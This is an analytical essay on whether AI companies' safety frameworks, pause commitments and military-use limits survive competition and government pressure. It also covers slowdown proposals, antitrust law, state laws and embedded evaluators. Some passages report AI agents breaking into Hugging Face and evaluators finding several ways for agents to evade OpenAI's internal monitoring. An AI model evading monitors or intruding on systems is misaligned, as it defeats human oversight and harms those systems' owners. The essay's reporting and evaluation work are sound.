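Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended its policy change to employees in February 2025. According to CNBC, he said that strict prohibitions no longer suited the more nuanced conversations Google was having about its technology, and that the company still went by whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. After the 2026 deal, Google said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

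Many people think a company acts responsibly when it supplies a democracy's armed forces on that democracy's terms. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei or Pichai. If American companies hold back, soldiers may have to fight with worse tools than their enemies. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the product will do.

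That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to punish the supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company, and Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that it had needed to act quickly. The argument from democracy also assumes that the law already reflects what voters want, but Congress has never decided whether the government may use AI to analyze purchased data about Americans on a large scale.

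### Criticism of Anthropic's military work

Some of Anthropic's critics think it was already too close to the military. In 2024 it announced a partnership with Palantir, which makes software for armies and intelligence agencies. Timnit Gebru, the former leader of Google's AI ethics team, responded by mocking Anthropic's professed concern about risks to humanity.

Palantir was also involved in a disputed episode over the January 2026 raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the raid. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the raid.

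The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order. The military was reportedly still using Claude in Palantir's Maven targeting system. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported.

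His answer exposes a weakness in Anthropic's position. Its two limits were promises by the customer that the company could neither check nor enforce technically. They were also narrow. The ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, and the objection to autonomous weapons rested largely on Claude's unreliability, so that objection may disappear as the models improve.

### The price of saying no

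The $200 million agreement was worth roughly four days of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, but the punishment threatened to cost the company far more. Anthropic told the court that it might lose at least half of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026 if the government's measures stood. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Amodei knew about Hegseth's threats when he refused, so his refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic will risk serious losses for a principle.

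The refusal may have benefited Anthropic financially. In April the appeals court noted evidence that it had, in an order reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Amodei had told employees that the public or the media "see us as the heroes" and that Claude was second in the App Store. He had also said that the label would not affect the vast majority of customers. Anthropic's revenue has since grown enormously. But nobody could have counted on that in February, when Hegseth was trying to cut the company off from every military contractor, including some of its main suppliers of computing power.

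Profit is a weaker explanation for Google's choice than it first seems. Google also had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, less than 0.1% of Alphabet's yearly revenue. It had more reason to fear the government, which was suing it over its monopolies and had just tried to cripple a competitor. Shareholders and the president pushed Google in the same direction, and the public record does not show whose pressure mattered more.

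Competition made the government's threats more effective. The Pentagon could do without Claude because other companies were ready to replace it, so Anthropic's refusal changed who supplied the military more than what the military could do. If OpenAI, xAI and Google had also insisted on binding limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them or give up the best American models. But each company could expect the others to take the work if it refused.

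## Have the companies' safety promises survived competition?

All five leading American developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a company will require if a model has certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic wrote the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar rules. The frameworks cover catastrophic misuse and loss of control, not everyday harm to users. Some of the early ones included a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the required safeguards were missing. A pause hurts a company most when a rival is close behind, so competition puts these promises under pressure, as the Pentagon's demand did with limits on military use.

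### How OpenAI applied its rules to Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for hacking ability. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model, even if it doesn't plan a release, because thieves could steal the model or the model could attack someone during a test.

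On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, its next model. The framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists safeguards including isolated test environments, limits on the networks and tools Astra could reach, and stronger encryption of its weights. OpenAI suspended any work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also introduced monitoring that aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and needs about 20% more computing power.

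On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI decided to release the model but limit access to its most powerful hacking tools. It warned customers that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

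The rules changed what OpenAI did, and following them took some time and computing power. But OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the remaining risk is small enough. An internal group of managers recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can overrule it. Reviewers criticized this arrangement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

OpenAI can also change the rules. On August 18 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were nearing or reaching the thresholds (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The old text may well need replacing, but when a company rewrites its rules just as a model reaches their thresholds, outsiders have to trust its reasons. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for these assessments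 in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026)).

The new rules could be stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes the most rigorous kind of documentation, like that used in aviation, as a goal.

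### Four pause commitments, then and now

| Company | Original commitment | Current commitment | Does it depend on competitors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | "Not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards (2023) | Keep existing safeguards, but "cannot commit" to the most ambitious ones alone | Yes, explicitly |
| OpenAI | Stop developing a model whose risk stays critical despite safeguards (2023) | No release at the High threshold, and no unprotected development at the Critical one, until risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Partly, since OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards |
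| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards are not ready (2024) | No effective pause commitment, in the judgment of a Future of Life Institute reviewer | Yes, in the reviewers' judgment |
| Meta | Stop developing a model with critical risk (2025) | Continue developing such a model only once safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | Partly, through its definition of critical risk |

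The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought all four companies had retreated. They objected most to a feature they saw in every developer's rules, that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

The charge is weakest against Meta, whose April 2026 framework still allows further development of a critical-risk model only with safeguards. But one of Meta's tests for critical risk is whether a model would enable a catastrophe that nothing else would, so Meta could give its own model a lower rating if a rival had already released a similar one.

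### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic's change matters most because other companies had copied its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels" or not go ahead. The framework defined a series of safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, which includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

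Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. It no longer includes the pause commitment in its earlier form or the series of levels for future models. Anthropic also no longer promises security strong enough to stop a government from stealing its model weights, and instead recommends that level of security for the whole industry. It kept all its existing safeguards.

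Anthropic dropped one threshold as its models approached it. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10 it decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult", according to the policy's update page (Anthropic (2026)). Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, for AI that could double the pace of AI progress. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it released the previous model.

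### What replaced the old commitments

One of the two kinds of document Anthropic introduced, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that the company calls ambitious but not binding. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress toward them. One goal was to find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

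Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the dangers. These reports cover some models that the company uses only internally. Williams and Freund write that no other frontier company explains such decisions in a structured way.

The chief executive and a designated officer approve each report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals already create similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve too. The trust can block a decision by refusing its approval only in that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires an outside review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and omits important information. In April, Anthropic also let the trust request an outside review of any report and gave it the power to approve the reviewers.

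### Why Anthropic thinks pausing alone could backfire

Anthropic's main argument was that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

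The company gave other reasons when it announced the new policy (Anthropic (2026)). It had expected thresholds to produce clear evidence that would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But this did not prove that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial was inconclusive. Governments had also moved slowly. No company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone, including protection against the most capable spy agencies, which the research organization RAND called "currently not possible".

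The old promise also gave Anthropic's staff a reason to deceive themselves about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could have forced the company to stop. Williams and Freund think an honest account of the limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they came to view the new policy more favorably after studying it.

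Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote. Many people thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

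### The case the new promises leave out

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, all of which concern models at or near the new, higher research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic is ahead, with clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
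| Strong evidence shows that every rival at this level can contain catastrophic risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic does not promise to delay when a close rival is careless. Critics think a pause commitment is needed most in that case, because the temptation to continue is greatest. They argue that a company loses little by pausing if it has a large lead or if its rivals are equally careful.

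Anthropic would reply that a pause might do harm in exactly that case. The invented two-firm example gives this argument limited support, since one firm's care helped outsiders only a little when its rival was hasty. But the example leaves out the safety research and political influence that Anthropic fears losing, as well as the warning that a pause would give. If a leading company gave up revenue because it thought its own model was too dangerous, governments and the public would probably take more notice than if it reached the same conclusion in a Risk Report and then justified the release.

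Conditional promises can help companies that would each be careful if the others were. But one company has to act first, and Anthropic wants strong evidence about every relevant competitor, though it admits it will often lack enough information. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all spoken in favor of being able to pause, but none has offered to go first.

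Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the index's reviewers, accused the companies of planning to release models "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so" (Future of Life Institute). That is too harsh a description of Anthropic's policy, which requires the company to justify the risks publicly. But the policy allows Anthropic to release a model it considers dangerous in absolute terms if it thinks the benefits are large enough or the model adds little to the danger from rivals.

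Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could have promised more without depending on anyone else. For example, it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic slowed down in November 2026, although its policy did not require it to. It had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced a six-week delay, which he might extend if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

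Press accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to a model's release and limits on employees' use of it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. It was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, besides the dozens it had already moved.

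The delay is better evidence of voluntary caution than OpenAI's pause in August, because Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. But Anthropic was under public pressure. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect a six-week delay to do lasting damage, though they may also have been reacting to rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Because shareholders welcomed the delay, it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a pause threatened its position.

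Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, while Anthropic, acting alone, will try a wait of 14 days. He still rejects a general pause, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise does not depend on competitors, but he does not say what evidence would convince the company, or name anyone outside it who could decide.

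### How often companies keep their word

Few independent studies measure whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the commitments they made in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, with an average of 17%. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so a low mark may reflect secrecy rather than poor security.

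In October 2024 Anthropic reported several ways it had fallen short in the first year of its safety policy. For example, it had finished one set of tests three days late and had sometimes left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Leaving out those techniques is the more serious lapse, because a model that seems less capable than it is may not trigger the safeguards it needs. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had created more than minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse than less frequent ones.

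Anthropic's policy now requires an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed the required procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time without judging whether the company should have released the model. xAI has a more basic problem, since the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its release decisions.

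### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is the broadest recent comparison. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Each graded the areas closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across areas, counting an A as 4, a C as 2 and an F as 0.

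| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |

The highest overall grade was only a C+, which went to Anthropic. Companies received their lowest grades for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies, which scored above the rest because of their research and support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The reviewers also doubted that companies could rely on reading a model's internal workings or written reasoning, because detecting a dangerous goal does not remove it.

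The small changes at the top mean almost nothing. Anthropic's overall score fell by about 0.01, which is the effect of one reviewer out of five lowering a company's grade in one area by a single step, such as from B to B-. The panel also had one new member, and the institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military use. xAI's fall is too large to dismiss in this way, though some of it may reflect missing information, because xAI failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time. The reviewers also cited Grok's sexualized images of children, a real harm that missing information does not explain.

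Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey either. The institute cannot check most of what companies tell it, and acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor safety from poor disclosure. Only one of the six areas, current harms, is mainly about outcomes, so outcomes count for roughly a sixth of the total. The evidence also stops a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

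Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute that published the grades has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". A panel less worried about extinction would probably have given higher grades for existential safety, though it might have ranked the companies in a similar order. Mistral, which came last, complained that the method penalizes companies that release their weights and let customers add their own safeguards.

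Comparing how models behave avoids some of these problems, because the results do not depend on what a company chooses to publish about its policies. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that an independent tracker found large differences in December 2026 in how safely leading models act as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Such tests cannot show whether a company would hold back a dangerous model.

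### Does legal form predict the score?

The two public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI, took the top two places. If legal form were unrelated to the scores, the chance of these two leading the nine companies would be one in 36, so the result is probably not just luck.

But two companies are too few to show that legal form caused their scores. The founders of both feared unsafe AI, which could explain both the legal form and the scores. The three highest-scoring companies also make some of the most capable models, so they have more dangers to test for and get more attention from regulators. And one of the index's indicators rewards companies whose legal structure puts safety before profit, so the scores partly measure legal form itself.

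Scores vary far more among the ordinary corporations than between Google and OpenAI. Google DeepMind scored only 0.27 below OpenAI but 1.36 above xAI, which was a public benefit corporation for about its first year. Public benefit status also did not prevent companies from retreating from pause commitments. The reviewers found such retreats at two public benefit corporations and two ordinary companies.

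## Can rivals or governments ease the pressure to race?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have weakened their pause commitments, yet their leaders now say AI development should slow down, preferably under rules that also bind their competitors. They mainly fear losing control of AI that helps build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

A company can honestly prefer a rule for all firms over making a promise alone. In the invented two-firm example, both firms do better if both take care than if both rush, so even a selfish firm gains from a rule that makes both take care. A firm that takes care alone loses money, and the expected harm to outsiders falls by only a fifth as much as it would if both firms took care.

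A company that only wanted to look responsible would also ask for a law, because the request doesn't restrict the company until the law passes. A company's actions in the meantime are better evidence of its motives.

### The standards body and the staff letter

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. It would cover any company whose models reach certain technical benchmarks, and would update its tests as models improve. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review before release, but if the danger grew, the body could become stricter and even coordinate a slowdown. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that other AI leaders endorsed the idea. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed it publicly.

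Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the body found a model dangerous. Other critics pointed out that a review before release would miss any model that a company used only internally. A company could use such a model to speed up its own research.

On July 28, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not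 yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that no single company or country can do so alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The tools would presumably include ways to check how much computing power a rival is putting into research. Without them, a company that kept to a joint limit could not tell whether the others were keeping to it too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy lets a firm build up a lead before its rival responds, which is a reason to develop such checks before they are needed.

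### The September call and the waiting period

Dario Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Hassabis all backed him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

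The White House responded with a one-page voluntary accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord's four layers of checks include outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it "a start".

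On November 30 Amodei outlined a law to go with it. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally. A government agency, or testers it licensed, would examine the most capable models and could block their training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The agency would also stop models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains that Amodei prefers these thresholds to a cap on computing power because they reward companies for making models safer.

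The plan's most unusual part would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory needs four months to build a model, and that each new model halves the time needed to build its successor. The laboratory would finish four models in seven and a half months (4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5). With a 90-day wait after each of the first three, it would need about sixteen and a half months. The wait would also keep models at least three months apart, however fast AI became at research. In practice the delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

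Anthropic's own 14-day wait would stretch the total in this example to only about nine months. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Comparing 14 days with 60 to 90 days gives a rough idea of how much caution Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone.

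Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay the same day. They want shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could raise these limits only after proving that their safeguards work. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify a role for government, a waiting period or a means of enforcement. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

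### Meta's refusal

Mark Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown. He repeated this to the Financial Times in October, the week Meta released Muse Wonder and, in his view, reached the frontier. Forlini argues that a slowdown is only as effective as its weakest link, so Meta's refusal could mean no slowdown at all.

A holdout matters more the closer it is to the lead. After Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025, the leading companies could have paused for months without Meta overtaking them, but they no longer have that margin. Still, the weakest-link argument is slightly overstated, because if the others slowed down, fewer companies would be pushing the technology forward and Meta would have less reason to hurry.

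Zuckerberg would rather let each lab set its own pace. He argues that customers and courts already punish careless developers, and that the greater danger is a few institutions controlling the most powerful AI. A joint slowdown would give such institutions a say over how fast everyone else develops AI. A lab also knows its own models better than an agency does and can stop when it finds a fault, as he says Meta did when it delayed its Muse agent.

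Laboratories in the race set their own pace. A company will stop to fix a fault that would drive customers away, but it has less reason to stop for a danger that falls mostly on other people, so in those cases the pace it thinks is right will tend to be too fast.

### Chinese developers and open weights

The Trump administration's main objection to slowing down is China. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in his September essay that the American lead over authoritarian countries limits how far democracies can slow down.

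That lead is short. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public American models, roughly the length of a single 90-day wait. But the comparison leaves out the stronger models that American companies have not released. The wait would also restrict only one use of each model, so it would shorten the lead by less than three months.

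Amodei wants to protect the lead over China by keeping limits on advanced chip exports while seeking an agreement with the Chinese government. He welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It could help both countries respond to an accident, but it would not commit either to slowing down. Berkowitz found no comparable movement for restraint in China.

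Models with open weights are harder still to slow down, because nobody can impose a waiting period on people who have already downloaded them. They also have powerful supporters. Four days before the staff letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter calling for wider use of open-weight models, and more than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by August 3, according to *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026). If American labs slowed down, some of their customers would probably move to Chinese open models.

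### What antitrust law allows

The companies cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by the largest developers to delay better products would look much like such an agreement. The writer Cory Doctorow calls a pact like this "incredibly, fantastically illegal" in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026).

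A good motive might not make an agreement between rivals legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society said that low bids led to unsafe structures, but the court held that competitors may not defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. There are good reasons to be suspicious of these agreements. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls.

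Well before 2026, Alaga and Schuett's paper *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that a developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its work and notify other developers, who would pause similar work. The paper identified antitrust law as a major obstacle.

A company may lawfully slow down on its own, even in response to a rival's announcement, as long as the two have not agreed to it. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a rule, as the staff letter did, and they may obey a law that limits them all. In 1975 the Supreme Court also let brokers who were members of the New York Stock Exchange fix their commissions, because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission power to supervise the rates. Hassabis's standards body would therefore face less legal risk if a regulator supervised it.

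### Are the companies asking for protection?

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the shaping of regulation by an industry to benefit itself. Audits and risk assessments are largely fixed costs. A big laboratory that sells one family of models can absorb them, but a small firm that adapts dozens of models for business customers might not be able to. In September, Sacks had argued that the companies needed nobody's permission to slow down. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do it voluntarily, and said that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", Berkowitz reports.

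The point about costs depends on which companies a law covers. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a start-up that can afford to train a frontier model could probably afford an audit. Exempting small models also carries a risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

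The companies have partly met Sacks's dare. Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks, and Parekh reports that OpenAI disclosed a pause in training its most capable models in September. Both have done less on their own than they want everyone to do together. In the two-firm example, a sincere company with unrestrained rivals would act this way, but Sacks would expect the same of a bluffing company.

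Doctorow thinks AI executives fear their competitors more than their products. Customers can easily switch chatbots. Makers of AI gadgets told him they could change suppliers with a click, and he says many of OpenAI's best customers left for Claude after a major update. Each company must therefore keep spending on new models to keep its customers. He argues that the companies would love to stop this spending, and that fear of superintelligence could lead the government to let them stop competing and to protect them from cheap Chinese models.

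Doctorow is probably right about the economics. If he is, a company that slows down alone will quickly lose customers. But an executive can want relief from an expensive race and also be right that it is dangerous. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares depend on growth, believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, according to VandeHei and Allen. Amodei also asks for policies that a company seeking protection would be unlikely to want. He would let states pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he does not want developers to escape lawsuits by showing they followed the rules.

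Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive the race, but points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that keeps companies in their current order benefits the leader. Karpf objects most to letting the industry police itself. This is a strong objection to the White House accord but a weaker one to the November plan, under which a public agency would make the decisions. But the agency would need expertise concentrated in the companies it regulates. Scott fears that a few developers would become indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules.

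### Three state laws

Congress has passed none of this, but three states have passed laws on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favors free markets, describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The dates and duties below come mostly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

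| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in the other two states, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

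California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a $1 million fine equals less than eight minutes of its revenue. New York's legislature originally passed a bill with fines ten times as high and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines.

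None of the three laws limits how fast companies develop AI. California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it has published, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026.

These laws mostly reveal how companies behave under pressure rather than reduce that pressure, but they can still affect incentives indirectly. An incident report, required within 72 hours, gives customers a reason to leave and victims evidence for a lawsuit, and damages can be far larger than the fine. As in the two-firm example, liability makes a company more careful only if the expected damages are large enough. The Illinois audits may help by making it harder for a company to describe its conduct too favorably.

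### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than it publishes. Anthropic has given six METR staff employee-like access and compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

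OpenAI followed about a month later with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

OpenAI's decision is a good recent example of what Amodei calls a race to the top. He says Anthropic encourages such copying by asking its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. Anthropic cannot take all the credit for OpenAI's decision, because the White House accord had also called for outside evaluators.

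METR's work has already led to changes. In October it reported that one of its researchers and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. According to The Straits Times, METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Outsiders could see from this how fast the race was going, but it gave no company a reason to slow down.

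METR is less independent than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. A bank examiner works for a government that can restrict or close the bank, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiner. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and an evaluator that wants to stay has a reason to soften its criticism. Amodei's proposed law would remove that reason by making access compulsory.

The evaluators also have ties to the companies. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so one of OpenAI's assessors is partly owned by a competitor. Neither tie proves bias, and most people who understand frontier models have worked with the people who build them. Google had the same difficulty in 2015, when its safety board included two future backers of OpenAI.

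### The power to stop a model

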